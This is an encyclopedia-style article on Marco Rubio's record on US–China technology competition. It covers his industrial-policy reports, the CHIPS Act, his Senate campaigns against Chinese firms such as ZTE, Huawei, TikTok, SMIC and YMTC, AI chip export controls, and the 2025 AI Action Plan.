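# Marco Rubio on US–China AI competition and technology export controls

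## Rubio's offices and his case for industrial policy, 2011–2024

Marco Rubio, a Republican, represented Florida in the US Senate for fourteen years before becoming Secretary of State in January 2025 and also national security adviser that May. In the Senate he was one of the more persistent China hawks, the politicians who favour confronting China and especially restricting its access to technology. Much of that confrontation now concerns artificial intelligence. Training and running AI models takes large numbers of specialised processors, chiefly Nvidia's, and the US government uses export controls to limit how many China can get. These rules ban the export of certain goods, software or know-how to certain countries or buyers, or require a licence for it. Rubio came to the subject through manufacturing, and most of his arguments about China before 2025 rest on a theory about factories,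 wages and what a government should ask of its companies.

Rubio served in the Florida House of Representatives from 2000 and was its speaker from 2006 to 2008. He entered the US Senate in 2011, where he could introduce bills, vote, and write letters that the executive branch was free to ignore. In 2019 and 2020 he also chaired the Committee on Small Business and Entrepreneurship, which has no authority over export controls, and had its staff write reports on China. He became acting chairman of the Intelligence Committee in May 2020 and was its vice chairman, the senior member of the minority party, from 2021. Both posts gave him classified briefings and a role in overseeing the intelligence agencies. As Secretary of State he runs American diplomacy and the visa system. He has also served as national security adviser, coordinating the departments on the president's behalf, which involved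 him in the administration's debate over selling chips to China.

### How US technology restrictions work

None of these offices put Rubio in charge of export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces most of them, and it does not report to the Secretary of State. The State Department licenses arms exports. For the commercial goods that BIS handles, State reviews licence applications alongside Commerce, Defense and Energy, but does not have the final say. A licence is permission to send a particular item to a particular buyer. BIS can grant it, refuse it or attach conditions, and for some buyers its stated policy is to presume refusal.

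The tools differ in what triggers them. If AI chips are powerful enough to fall under a control on that class of goods, the seller needs a licence whoever the Chinese buyer is. The Entity List is Commerce's list of foreign organisations to which suppliers may not send listed goods without a licence, and those goods can include quite ordinary ones. Without the foreign direct product rule, a Chinese company could easily escape either restriction by ordering equivalent chips from a factory in Taiwan. The rule extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology or equipment, and it applies widely because almost every advanced chip plant uses American machines or design software.

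If the company tries instead to buy an American chip designer, the deal goes to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which the Treasury chairs. CFIUS examines foreign purchases for risks to national security and can impose conditions on them. The president can block a deal. A law of August 2018 widened CFIUS's powers and made filing mandatory for some sensitive acquisitions. The Coalition for Prosperous America's *Senator Rubio*, a commentary from a group that favours trade protection, places this change among the first Trump administration's measures against technology theft.

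### The 2019 reports

Rubio argued that these defensive tools would not be enough, and he first set out his economic case at length in February 2019, soon after taking over the Small Business Committee. *Made in China 2025 and the Future of American Industry* (Senate Committee on Small Business and Entrepreneurship staff, 2019) examined the plan Beijing had announced in 2015 to lead in ten industries: aerospace, robotics, new energy vehicles, shipping, information technology including AI, biotechnology, power generation, railways, new materials and agricultural machinery. The plan's targets for 2025 included Chinese firms holding 40 percent of the world market for mobile telecommunications equipment and 45 percent for rail equipment.

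Defenders of trade with China usually argued that China would make cheap consumer goods while Americans moved up to making expensive ones. Rubio's staff answered that this had not happened for the US economy as a whole, and that in important areas China had moved up instead. They argued that markets respond to the terms governments set, so a state that stays neutral while others compete for valuable industries may lose them. "'Not choosing' is a choice," they wrote. In their view, the US already had an industrial policy (government action to build up chosen industries through subsidies, tax rules, procurement or trade protection), whether or not it admitted to one, and should choose its priorities deliberately. They wanted to prioritise manufacturing, arguing that it offers steadier work than services and that large plants support small suppliers around them. They did not want to copy China,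 whose debt-driven state investment they thought wasteful.

The staff relied mostly on export data. Exports are useful evidence because a government can make its own citizens buy local products but cannot make foreigners do so, and because importing countries also record the trade, so nobody has to rely on Beijing's figures. In 32 categories of expensive capital goods, such as turbines, machine tools and locomotives, China's share of world exports had nearly caught up with the American share by 2017. This is decent evidence that China was gaining ground, but weaker evidence that the two countries were close to equal, because the comparison leaves out aircraft, the top US export to China that year at $16.3 billion, and counts the full value of Chinese exports that may contain foreign parts. The staff acknowledged the problem with foreign parts and used value-added data elsewhere to get around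 it.

In information technology, China had overtaken the US in exports of communications and computing equipment, by $151 billion in intermediate goods and $111 billion in capital goods, but it still bought more than 90 percent of its chips abroad because it had not mastered the machines that make them. The report covered AI in part of one paragraph, alongside quantum computing, and said that the Chinese AI industry had grown 67 percent in a year and was producing more patents and papers than the American one. When Rubio held a hearing on the report later that month, he asked the economist Brad Setser where China had already overtaken the United States. Setser's reply began "In general China still lags", according to the Senate Committee on Small Business and Entrepreneurship's *Rubio Chairs Hearing on His Made in China 2025 Report*.

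The aircraft chapter contains the part of the argument Rubio returned to most often. At least ten American suppliers had formed joint ventures in China to work on the C919, a passenger jet that Beijing intended to replace the Boeing 737. Each had a sound commercial reason to take part, but together they were helping to build a competitor to one of America's most successful exports. Rubio's staff concluded that a trade policy based only on what US firms want can work against the national interest.

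As a defence against the Chinese plan, the staff promoted a bill by Rubio and the Democrat Tammy Baldwin. It would have required Commerce to impose export controls on sensitive technology used in the targeted sectors, barred Chinese investors from buying majority stakes in US companies supplying those sectors, and treated the whole plan as a subsidy open to retaliatory duties. It would also have ended a 1984 tax treaty that lowered taxes on Chinese investment income. At home, the staff wanted to let companies deduct the full cost of new plant and research immediately, and to make that change permanent. They also wanted more federal finance for small innovative firms, larger wage subsidies, and an end to the tax advantage of share buybacks, in which a company buys its own stock.

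The buyback proposal was unusual for a Republican, and it anticipated the next report. In covering the proposal, CNN (2019) noted that announced buybacks had jumped 71 percent in 2018, while fixed business investment rose 8.2 percent over the first three quarters. The February report cited a comparison from the venture capitalist Michael Moritz. Between 2015 and 2017, the five biggest American technology groups spent $228 billion on buybacks and dividends, while their five Chinese counterparts spent $10.7 billion.

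Rubio's second report, *American Investment in the 21st Century*, appeared in May 2019. It argued that since the 1970s businesses and policymakers had put high short-term returns to investors ahead of long-term capabilities, so that finance now drove growth more than innovation in physical production did, according to the summary in the Senate Committee on Small Business and Entrepreneurship's *Rubio Releases Report on Domestic Investment*. Rubio blamed shareholder primacy, the doctrine that a company exists to maximise returns to its owners. He wrote, in a passage quoted in BloombergQuint's *Rubio's Corporate Investment Plan Could Make Him Popular on Left*, that it tilts companies towards "returning money quickly and predictably to investors" and leads them to spend less on research and to undervalue their workers.

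Few disputed that American private investment had fallen. Stansbury and Summers (2019), in *What Marco Rubio gets right — and wrong — about the decline of American investment*, called the report thoughtful and the decline steady and substantial, though their title suggests they did not accept all of the report. It is harder to establish that high payouts to shareholders caused the decline. A company with few good projects will return cash to its owners, so high payouts may be a result of weak investment. Shareholders can also put the money into other firms. The February report had already conceded that the link between buybacks and investment varies by sector and type of firm.

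### Common-good capitalism

In a November 2019 speech at the Catholic University of America, Rubio named the theory "common-good capitalism" and made a moral case for it, drawing on Pope Leo XIII's 1891 encyclical on labour. He meant a free market whose growth the country deliberately channels to benefit its people. Di Corpo (2019) reported that he told the students the political right had defended the right of business to make a profit but neglected workers' right to share in the benefits they create. This was a real change from his earlier position. Bloom (2019), in *Does Marco Rubio's 'common good capitalism' go far enough?*, recalled that Rubio had read Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged*, a libertarian favourite, twice in his first term as a state legislator, and had run for president in 2016 as an optimistic defender of free enterprise.

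China was also part of Rubio's reasoning. In remarks carried by The Washington Times (2019), he said the US could not leave people idle when it faced a competitor with three times its population. He made the link explicit a month later in a speech at the National Defense University. The published text, *American Industrial Policy and the Rise of China* (Rubio, 2019), calls for a "pro-American industrial policy". Rubio said the industries China meant to dominate were the same ones that would provide dignified work for Americans, so no future trade agreement could settle the matter by itself. He also claimed precedent, saying the US had relied on government and business working together for national security from the Second World War to the space race.

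This combines national security and job creation, which do not always favour the same industries. A chip plant may matter far more to national security than a furniture factory but employ fewer people. *America's Economic Troubles Are Bigger than China*, an early sceptical essay in The American Mind, noted that Rubio defined security broadly by including the creation of dignified jobs, and argued that he blamed Beijing for too many of America's problems.

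### The 2024 verdict on Made in China 2025

Five years after the first report, Rubio's Senate office reviewed the results of the Chinese plan. *The World China Made* (2024) concluded that China had become the strong industrial power it hoped to be. Of the ten sectors, his staff judged China the world leader in electric vehicles, power generation, shipbuilding and high-speed rail. They saw substantial progress without leadership in aerospace, biotechnology, new materials, robotics and semiconductors, and failure only in agricultural machinery.

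The evidence for the four leading sectors is strong on volume. Beijing had aimed for annual sales of 3 million domestically made electric vehicles by 2025, and buyers in China bought 6 million in 2023, plus 2.8 million plug-in hybrids. China held more than 80 percent of the solar supply chain. US naval intelligence estimated China's shipbuilding capacity at over 200 times that of the United States. The staff were more careful about quality than Rubio was in his foreword, where he calls China the most powerful adversary in living memory. They noted that Korean yards were still the first choice for gas tankers, that China had missed its nuclear capacity target for 2020, and that at least 40 percent of the C919's components were imported, including its engines.

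The 2024 report gives semiconductors their own chapter, but not AI. China remained several generations behind in making advanced chips and depended on foreign design software and lithography machines (which print circuits onto silicon), after the state had spent perhaps more than $150 billion over a decade. The chipmaker SMIC had nonetheless used older equipment to produce a fairly advanced processor for a Huawei phone. Rubio's staff concluded that China's difficulties would grow if a future administration were more diligent about refusing export licences for its blacklisted chipmakers. They worried more about the older chips used in cars and weapons, for which China was building dozens of plants, and about the packaging and testing of finished chips. Their claim about packaging relies on mistakenly counting Amkor, an Arizona company, as Chinese.

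The important shift for Rubio's wider argument was in the policies his staff recommended. They wrote that keeping American know-how out of Chinese hands suited only the shrinking number of sectors where the US still led, because there was little left to steal in the others. They called for a bold industrial policy combined with deregulation, and for trade barriers that could catch Chinese goods arriving through third countries.

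The study alone is not enough to support that conclusion. By its own account, it assessed only whether China had reached its goals, not whether China's policy tools were the right ones or whether they had helped or harmed. Some of its findings also count against the conclusion: the collapse of the state-backed chip group Tsinghua Unigroup, corruption purges at the national chip fund, and an official Chinese investigation into fraud in farm-machinery subsidies. Foreign companies in China were also less impressed by their Chinese rivals' progress. In the Rhodium Group survey behind the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Was Made in China 2025 Successful*, 62 percent of them expected Chinese competitors to need another five to ten years to reach technological parity.

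### The CHIPS Act and the free-market objection

By then Congress had passed the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, an industrial policy for the sector Rubio's staff cared about most. The Act provided $52.7 billion for American semiconductor research, production and training, plus a 25 percent tax credit for investment in chip plants, according to a summary by the union CWA (2022). Rubio had argued for this kind of help. He said in the Fox Business interview *Marco Rubio warns chips bill has loopholes that benefit China* that Americans would never be able to make chips without it, because the Chinese government subsidised the companies they were competing against.

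Rubio was among the 32 senators who voted against advancing the bill, according to the Congressional Record. It went forward with 64 votes, and he voted against its passage the next day, 27 July 2022. After he voted against a related competition bill earlier that year, the Florida Democratic Party's *Marco Rubio Votes Against Bipartisan Bill To Create New Good Paying Jobs* (2022) called him too weak to stand up to China.

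Rubio said he opposed the bill because its conditions on the money were too weak. In a written statement quoted by VOA (2022), he said that "corporate interests stripped meaningful safeguards from this package and blocked consideration of others". He predicted that Beijing would steal technology the bill had paid for and that subsidised companies would make more chips in China. Two weeks later he repeated his objections to a room of chip executives in Florida, but told them he supported the bill's aim (Florida Politics, *Marco Rubio defends vote against chips bill in room full of microchip executives*). The law does bar recipients from materially expanding advanced chipmaking in China for ten years, with exceptions for older chips, so the disagreement was over how tight the conditions should be. Seventeen Republicans voted for the bill because they thought the conditions were tight enough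 or that competition with China mattered more.

The vote is consistent with Rubio's writing since 2019, which argued that public money should bind companies to national priorities. The CHIPS Act is also his critics' best example. Free-market economists have long objected that governments rarely get to carry out industrial policy as they designed it, because the firms with the most at stake lobby over the details, and by Rubio's own account this happened to the act.

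Rubio answered the objection in spring 2024 with an essay in the journal *National Affairs* and an op-ed in The Washington Post. He wrote, in lines quoted by Bakich (2024) in *Rubio Says Biden Administration 'Has Done Industrial Policy Wrong'*, that the country needed industrial policy to rebuild manufacturing, but that President Biden had done it badly by pursuing a "green transition" when the priorities should have been the industrial base and the working class. Critics soon replied. A writer at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, pointed to nearly 600,000 unfilled manufacturing jobs in February 2024, which count against the idea that a lack of factory work lies behind America's social troubles. The writer added that China, the world's leading manufacturer, also has falling marriage and birth rates. National Review carried the narrower objection that industrial policy can steer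 money to an industry but will not deliver the promised jobs. Reason's *Marco Rubio Is Wrong About Industrial Policy* argued that his case amounted to trusting industrial policy when he was the one directing it.

Rubio answered that the free market his critics preferred does not exist. In a sentence from the op-ed quoted in *Old Lessons for the New Right*, he wrote that Republicans used to leave such decisions to "the free market", which in practice meant "some combination of nationless corporations and Communist China". He also criticized one of his Cato critics by name on X. In a reply published by the Cato Institute, the critic said Rubio was now understating his own position, because he had gone beyond voicing concern about China and had called for aggressive government intervention. Rubio has the stronger argument on whether markets in chips or ships are free of state influence, since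 China's subsidies are large and well documented. He said less about how Washington would choose well or keep corporate interests from rewriting the next bill. According to *Old Lessons for the New Right*, the op-ed's positive proposals amounted to little more than support for "critical industries" and a reliance on export quotas.

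## Senate campaigns to restrict Chinese firms, capital and chips, 2017–2024

Rubio's efforts to restrict China produced more law than his industrial policy, which remained mostly a set of proposals. Usually working with Democrats, he sought to restrict one channel after another through which Chinese companies obtained American technology, money or data. When Congress would not act, or did not need to, he wrote to the Commerce Department. He repeatedly asked Commerce for tighter restrictions on chips than it was ready to impose, and it later adopted some of them.

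### ZTE, Huawei and surveillance equipment

Rubio's first big fight was with President Trump, a fellow Republican, over ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment. In April 2018 the Commerce Department banned American companies from supplying ZTE for seven years. ZTE had illegally shipped US goods to Iran and North Korea and then broken the resulting settlement. The ban threatened to put the company out of business, because it depended on American chips. In May Trump told Commerce to reconsider, and in June Commerce agreed to lift the ban in return for a $1 billion penalty and $400 million held in escrow.

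Rubio said ZTE was an espionage problem that a fine would not solve. He cosponsored an amendment to the annual defence bill that would restore the penalties if the president lifted them, according to the Office of Senator Chris Van Hollen's *Van Hollen Announces Bipartisan ZTE Amendment on Defense Bill*. The Senate passed the bill with the amendment by 85 votes to 10, according to Nextgov's *Senate moves to maintain ZTE sanctions* (2018). The Republican David Perdue had argued, like the White House, that the amendment would restrict the president in trade talks. House and Senate negotiators then removed it, and Commerce lifted the ban in July. Rubio was one of ten senators who voted against the final bill. It was his first vote against a defence bill, according to Klein's *Two US lawmakers criticise watered-down Senate bill that allows ZTE to survive*.

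He had more success in keeping Chinese equipment out of American networks. In 2020 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ordered carriers to remove equipment from companies it considered a security threat, but the order covered only purchases made with federal money, so carriers could still buy and install Huawei equipment with their own. Rubio and the Democrat Ed Markey introduced the Secure Equipment Act in May 2021 to stop the FCC from approving any new equipment from those companies. According to the FCC timeline, the House passed its version by 420 votes to 4, the Senate agreed without a recorded vote, and President Biden signed it on 11 November 2021. *Scalise, Eshoo, Rubio, Markey Celebrate President's Signing of "Secure Equipment Act"* (2021), from the Office of Representative Steve Scalise, lists the companies covered as Huawei, ZTE, the radio maker Hytera and the camera makers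 Hikvision and Dahua. The FCC adopted rules to implement the law a year later.

Rubio had also been pursuing the two camera makers over repression in Xinjiang since 2018, when he chaired the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, which monitors human rights in the country. China was then detaining hundreds of thousands of Uyghurs and other minorities in the region. In May, Rubio and his cochair, Representative Chris Smith, asked Commerce how American companies had been able to sell surveillance technology to Chinese police, according to the commission's *Chairs Ask Commerce Secretary Ross About Sale of Surveillance Technology* (2018). In August they named Hikvision and Dahua as candidates for sanctions. In September they asked Commerce to add Xinjiang's security agencies, and businesses profiting from them, to the Entity List, the commission announced. Commerce listed Hikvision, Dahua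 and several Chinese AI and facial-recognition companies in October 2019, citing the repression in Xinjiang. Rubio's share in the decision is hard to measure because it came thirteen months after the letter and other legislators had also pressed for it.

His role in the two Xinjiang laws is clearer. He sponsored the Uyghur Human Rights Policy Act, which authorised sanctions on people responsible for abuses and which Trump signed on 17 June 2020. After an earlier version of an import ban stalled in the Senate, Rubio reintroduced the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act in January 2021, and the Senate passed it in July. He then reconciled it with a House bill by the Democrat James McGovern, according to Crowell & Moring's *Congress Passes Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act* (2021). Biden signed the result on 23 December 2021. The law presumes that anything made wholly or partly in Xinjiang involved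 forced labour unless the importer proves otherwise. That put the burden of proof on industries such as solar power, which relied on the region for polysilicon.

Congress also restricted Chinese drones, though more slowly than telecoms equipment. Rubio was an original cosponsor of the American Security Drone Act, which Senator Rick Scott introduced in September 2019 to stop federal agencies from buying drones from China, chiefly those made by DJI, the market leader. Congress enacted it in December 2023 as part of a defence bill. The act limits what the government may buy and fund, but does not stop private owners from flying DJI drones they already had.

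### TikTok

In October 2019 Rubio asked the Treasury secretary to have CFIUS review the Chinese company ByteDance's 2017 purchase of Musical.ly, a lip-syncing app that ByteDance had since merged into TikTok. CFIUS can review a completed purchase that the parties never submitted to it. Rubio cited censorship, writing that there was "ample evidence" of TikTok removing material Beijing disliked, such as posts on the Hong Kong protests, according to Lawfare. CFIUS opened an investigation within weeks. Trump tried to ban TikTok in 2020, with Rubio's support, but the courts stopped him.

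CFIUS had still not settled the matter by December 2022, when Rubio introduced a bill with one House member from each party to ban TikTok. He reintroduced it in February 2023 and asked the majority leader for a vote but did not get one. Many senators preferred the RESTRICT Act, a rival bill with White House support that would have let Commerce review and block risky foreign technology case by case. Rubio objected, "It codifies the existing system, which has done nothing about TikTok", according to Communications Daily's *Rubio Against Bipartisan TikTok Bill Despite Growing Support* (2023). Martin Heinrich, a sponsor of the RESTRICT Act, replied that a decision based on a factual review would be easier to defend in court than a ban. Neither bill passed.

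Opponents of a ban said it would violate the free speech of the app's American users. Rubio answered on the Senate floor in March 2023 that "this is not a First Amendment issue", because the danger lay in how the company functioned, not in the content of the videos (Rubio 2023, *Relating to A National Emergency Declared By the President on March 2020*). He dismissed the objection too quickly. A month earlier, he had told the majority leader that Beijing could use the app both to collect data on Americans and to manipulate what they saw. The complaint about manipulation concerns speech, even if the speaker is a foreign government.

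Congress eventually chose to force a sale of TikTok. In March 2024 the House voted 352–65 for a bill requiring ByteDance to sell the app or see it shut out of the United States. Rubio and Mark Warner, the Democratic chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, endorsed the bill the same day. The measure then became part of a $95 billion aid package for Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan, which the Senate passed 79–18 in April. Newsweek lists Rubio among the noes, but he still praised the TikTok law, saying "It's official: Communist China is on the clock" in a statement carried by Florida Politics (2024). The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. It assumed that the First Amendment applied, and relied on the government's interest in protecting Americans' data.

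### Acquisitions, investment and universities

Rubio was also an original cosponsor of the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA), the bill behind the 2018 expansion of CFIUS. Until then, a Chinese investor could often avoid review by buying a minority stake, even one that came with a board seat or access to technical information. FIRRMA let the committee review such stakes in sensitive businesses. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Tom Cotton, Rubio and five colleagues urged the defence bill's negotiators to include both FIRRMA and the ZTE penalties. The negotiators kept FIRRMA but dropped the ZTE penalties, so his protest vote against the bill was also a vote against the CFIUS reform. He also supported the purpose of two other major China measures, the CHIPS Act and the TikTok package, but opposed the final bills.

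American investment in Chinese companies was harder to restrict. In 2019 the board that runs the retirement savings plan for federal employees and the military was about to move its international fund to an index that included Chinese shares, including Hikvision's. Rubio and the Democrat Jeanne Shaheen asked the board to reverse the decision, and in November they introduced a bill to require it. The bill did not pass, but the board shelved the move in May 2020 under pressure from the Trump administration, and in 2023 it chose an index without China. Rubio also challenged the index company MSCI over adding mainland Chinese shares to its benchmarks. Index funds buy whatever the benchmark holds, so one such decision can send billions of dollars into companies that few of the savers have heard of. He wanted US exchanges to remove Chinese companies that refused American audit inspections, and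 Congress enacted a similar bill by other senators in December 2020.

A broader proposal was to screen American investments in Chinese technology companies before they were made. In February 2023 Warner and Rubio drew on an Intelligence Committee hearing to press the Commerce Department to protect "American technology, investment, and talent", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Export Controls on China Urged*. That August Biden ordered limits on investment in Chinese chips, quantum computing and AI. Rubio dismissed the order as full of loopholes. The Senate had voted overwhelmingly in July to make companies report such investments, but the provision did not survive negotiations with the House.

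Rubio also campaigned against Confucius Institutes, the language and culture centres that the Chinese government funded on foreign campuses. In February 2018 he wrote to the Florida institutions that hosted them, asking for their closure and arguing that the centres spread Beijing's influence and discouraged criticism. They closed the institutes over the next two years. His bill to make such centres disclose more about their foreign backing did not become law. However, the 2018 defence act, which he voted against, barred Pentagon funding for Chinese-language teaching at universities that kept an institute.

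The same month, at an Intelligence Committee hearing, he asked the FBI director, Christopher Wray, about the counterintelligence risk from Chinese students, particularly in advanced science and mathematics. Wray said that the threat from China came from its whole society and that universities were naive about it. Asian American groups objected that this treated people as suspects because of where they came from. Their objection later gained some support when the Justice Department's China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage that began in 2018, brought several weak cases against academics. Prosecutors dropped one of these, against the MIT engineer Gang Chen, in January 2022. The department ended the programme the next month and acknowledged that it had created a perception of bias.

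Rubio usually responds to this objection by naming the Chinese Communist Party as the adversary, and he has worked for years on behalf of Chinese citizens whom the party persecutes. This does not fully answer the objection, because he was asking about students as a group. An investigator who cannot tell in advance which students Beijing has recruited or threatened must either look at all of them or first find evidence about individuals.

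### SMIC and YMTC

Rubio's dispute with Commerce over SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, was largely about the phrase "uniquely required". When Commerce put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020, it said it would presume refusal only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometres or below (smaller figures mean more advanced generations of manufacturing). It would consider other applications case by case. Very little equipment met that test, because most of the tools that etch and coat a 7-nanometre chip can also make much older ones. A supplier could therefore truthfully say that its machine had other uses.

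Rubio and Representative Michael McCaul complained within days that the rule would not cut SMIC off, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul and Rubio Call for Strengthening Entity List Rules for SMIC* (2020). They made their most detailed demands in March 2022, when they asked Commerce to raise the threshold to 16 nanometres, to replace "uniquely required" with "capable of producing", and to presume refusal for everything else, including the older deep ultraviolet lithography machines (Rubio and McCaul, 2022). They also wanted Commerce to apply the foreign direct product rule to SMIC.

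They noted that BIS was denying less than one percent of applications to sell to SMIC, whose sales had risen 39 percent in 2021. The sales figure is weak evidence because a worldwide shortage raised chipmakers' sales everywhere that year. The licensing figure is better evidence, though it leaves out sales that companies never applied to make. In October 2022 Commerce issued much wider controls on chipmaking equipment for China, and for processors it set the threshold at roughly the 16-nanometre generation that the two men had proposed. In December 2024 it tightened SMIC's own listing and extended the foreign direct product rule to equipment bound for certain Chinese chip plants.

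Rubio's opposition to Yangtze Memory Technologies Co. (YMTC) had more to do with market share than with the most advanced technology. YMTC makes NAND flash, the memory that stores a phone's photos and apps when the power is off. After reports in early 2022 that Apple might use YMTC's chips in iPhones, Rubio wrote to Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, in March. He said YMTC had links to the Chinese military, depended on subsidies, and could flood the market until American and allied memory makers merged, shrank or left. He cited a White House estimate that YMTC's capacity might reach 200,000 wafers a month, over twice Intel's. An order from Apple would have given YMTC steady income and a reputation for quality.

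The economic part of this argument is stronger than the military part, which relied on shared ownership and executives' affiliations. In a September letter, Warner and Rubio also wrote that buying from YMTC would bring "significant privacy and security vulnerabilities" into the supply chain, and they asked the director of national intelligence for a public review of the company. Daring Fireball's *Apple Faced Bipartisan Opposition When It Last Lobbied to Buy Chinese RAM* (2026) quotes the letter.

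By then the cause had support beyond the hawks. *U.S. senators Schumer, Warner join calls to blacklist Chinese chipmaker YMTC*, in Lincoln Daily News, reported that Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, had joined Rubio and five other senators in asking Commerce to blacklist YMTC. Commerce was investigating whether YMTC had illegally supplied Huawei. In October it put YMTC on the Unverified List, which covers companies whose use of American goods officials have been unable to check, and in December it moved YMTC to the Entity List. Apple dropped the plan. Because the listing does not itself forbid anyone to buy from YMTC, Apple could raise the idea again in 2026.

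### AI chips, waivers and lost sales

The October 2022 rule also imposed the first large-scale restrictions on AI chips. It covered only chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed of their connection to other chips. Nvidia responded with versions for China that kept the computing speed but slowed the connection. Rubio raised this with Commerce in May 2023. He called the rule "a step forward", but said the downgraded chips were still better than Chinese ones and that Chinese firms were bundling them to get the compute they needed. He was right on the technical point, because training a large model means running thousands of chips together, and a slower connection raises the cost without preventing the work. In October 2023 Commerce brought Nvidia's China versions under the rule by replacing the connection speed test with measures of total performance and performance relative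 to chip size.

Rubio failed to stop Commerce from extending waivers for foreign-owned chip factories in China. Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and TSMC of Taiwan had one-year waivers to keep supplying their plants there with restricted equipment. In June 2023, after reports that Commerce would extend the waivers, Rubio and Hawley (2023) wrote that this would help Chinese engineers copy and steal the technology. They also complained that the rule put no limits on older chips, which are also used in weapons, and that BIS had approved 88 percent of licence applications for China in 2021. That October, Commerce made the Korean companies' permission open-ended.

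The letter also bears on the objection American chipmakers pressed hardest. China was their largest market, and their trade association argued in 2023 that further restrictions would cost them revenue they needed for research while foreign rivals took the orders. Rubio and Hawley accepted part of this, warning that companies with waivers would "pick up market share" from the American, Dutch and Japanese firms that complied. They wanted to bind the foreign companies too. Rubio's YMTC letter implies a further answer, that the sales are temporary if subsidised Chinese competitors are going to push American firms out of the market anyway. If both points hold, the case for controls is good, but binding foreign companies depends on allied governments agreeing, and Seoul had lobbied hard for the waivers.

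Export controls could not reduce American dependence on Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips. Beijing claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force, and a war or blockade would cut off the supply to American companies and everyone else. Rubio wanted to make more chips in the United States, a goal he endorsed even as he voted against the CHIPS Act. At his confirmation hearing in January 2025, he said the US would have to deal with a crisis over Taiwan before the end of the decade unless Beijing decided that the consequences of intervening would be too severe.

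### Huawei's phone and Chinese self-reliance

Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro in late August 2023, while the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, was visiting China. Its main processor was a 7-nanometre chip from SMIC, a generation that US controls were supposed to keep out of China's reach. SMIC could not buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that other manufacturers use for the most advanced chips. Older lithography machines can make 7-nanometre chips by exposing each layer several times, but this is slower and spoils more chips. Chinese state media presented the phone as proof that American restrictions had sped up China's progress.

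Rubio drew the opposite conclusion in a letter to Raimondo that September. He wrote that Huawei's phone sales had fallen from 240 million to 60 million in a year once sanctions took effect, and that the company recovered because Commerce then licensed Qualcomm and Intel to sell it less advanced chips. He asked Commerce to revoke all of Huawei's remaining licences, apply the foreign direct product rule to SMIC, and list Huawei's other main Chinese suppliers. He acknowledged that the chip might have been made by an uneconomical process or from stockpiled parts. The fall in sales shows that the sanctions hurt Huawei, although part of it came from the company's 2020 sale of its budget brand, Honor, which was itself a result of the sanctions. It is weaker evidence that a stricter policy would have stopped SMIC, which already had many of the machines it needed.

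Raimondo called the reports "incredibly disturbing" and told senators she needed different tools (Lim, 2023, *Why U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo is calling Huawei's new phone*). By the following spring she was saying that the chip was years behind American ones and that this showed the controls were working (Silicon UK, *Raimondo Downplays Huawei Smartphone Chip*). But in late 2023 her department had suspended permission to supply SMIC's most advanced plant, according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *US targets China's top chipmaking plant after Huawei Mate 60 Pro*. Its head of export controls, Alan Estevez, told Congress in March 2024 that SMIC had "potentially" broken the law.

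In April 2024, Huawei announced a laptop with an Intel processor that could run AI tasks without a server connection. Rubio and Representative Elise Stefanik wrote a letter demanding that Commerce revoke all of Huawei's old licences at once (Office of Senator Marco Rubio, 2024). They argued that the chip would help China "race ahead in AI". This overstated what a laptop processor can do, since developers train frontier models in data centres on a different class of chip. Their complaint about enforcement was sounder, because Commerce had said more than a year earlier that it was assessing the licences, and they were still in force. Within two weeks of the letter, Commerce confirmed that it had revoked some of them.

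Rubio's last big chip campaign in the Senate tried to extend export controls to RISC-V, an instruction set that anyone can download. An instruction set is the list of basic commands that a processor understands and that software is written for. Companies normally license one from Arm or buy chips from Intel or AMD, which gives Washington some leverage, but RISC-V is free and open, and a Swiss-based foundation oversees it. In November 2023 Rubio joined members of the House China committee in asking Commerce to require Americans to get a licence before working with China on RISC-V. In a statement carried in Reuters' *US-China tech war*, he warned that unless Washington widened its controls to cover RISC-V, China would "one day surpass us as the global leader in chip design".

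Commerce made no commitment and had imposed no such requirement when Rubio left the Senate. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, called regulating RISC-V "legally tenuous and potentially counterproductive". US export controls generally do not cover published information, and China already has the specification. A licence requirement would mostly stop Americans from contributing to a standard that Chinese companies could keep developing without them. Turning an instruction set into a working chip also requires a detailed design and an advanced factory.

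The letter Rubio joined also contains some of the better evidence for the self-reliance objection. In it, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2023) wrote that Chinese membership of the RISC-V organisation had grown dramatically since 2018, as Washington was tightening its controls. Beijing had wanted its own chip industry well before that, as Rubio's staff showed in their 2019 report, but the controls gave Chinese companies a commercial reason to want one too. A company that might lose its American supplier at any time has good cause to buy a worse Chinese substitute, and those orders help the substitute improve. Rubio replied, in his letter on the Huawei phone, that China had probably exploited a patchwork of restrictions and licences, and that a stricter and more complete policy would have prevented this.

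## The State Department's AI diplomacy, visa rules and information policy, 2025–2026

As Secretary of State, Rubio could act on visas and diplomacy himself instead of writing letters asking other officials to, although the Commerce Department still controlled chip licences. Other people largely designed his department's AI diplomacy, but he personally announced and defended the department's new rules on foreign students and online speech.

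### The AI Action Plan and exports of the American AI stack

The White House published America's AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* lists its authors as White House science director Michael Kratsios, presidential AI and cryptocurrency adviser David Sacks, and Rubio, who signed as national security adviser rather than as Secretary of State. Rubio's signature commits him to the plan but is weak evidence that he shaped it. Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan* lists Dean Ball, an adviser in the White House science office, as the main staff drafter. The plan consists mostly of recommendations to federal agencies, so its effects depend on what each agency does.

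The plan assigned several of those recommendations to the State Department. With Commerce, the department would argue in international bodies for AI rules that favour innovation and counter Chinese influence over technical standards. It would also lead work on a diplomatic strategy for an AI alliance, whose members would adopt export controls that matched American ones. If allies sold China what American companies could not, the plan recommended using the foreign direct product rule and secondary tariffs to make them comply. In his 2023 letter with Hawley, Rubio had urged Commerce to bind foreign companies too.

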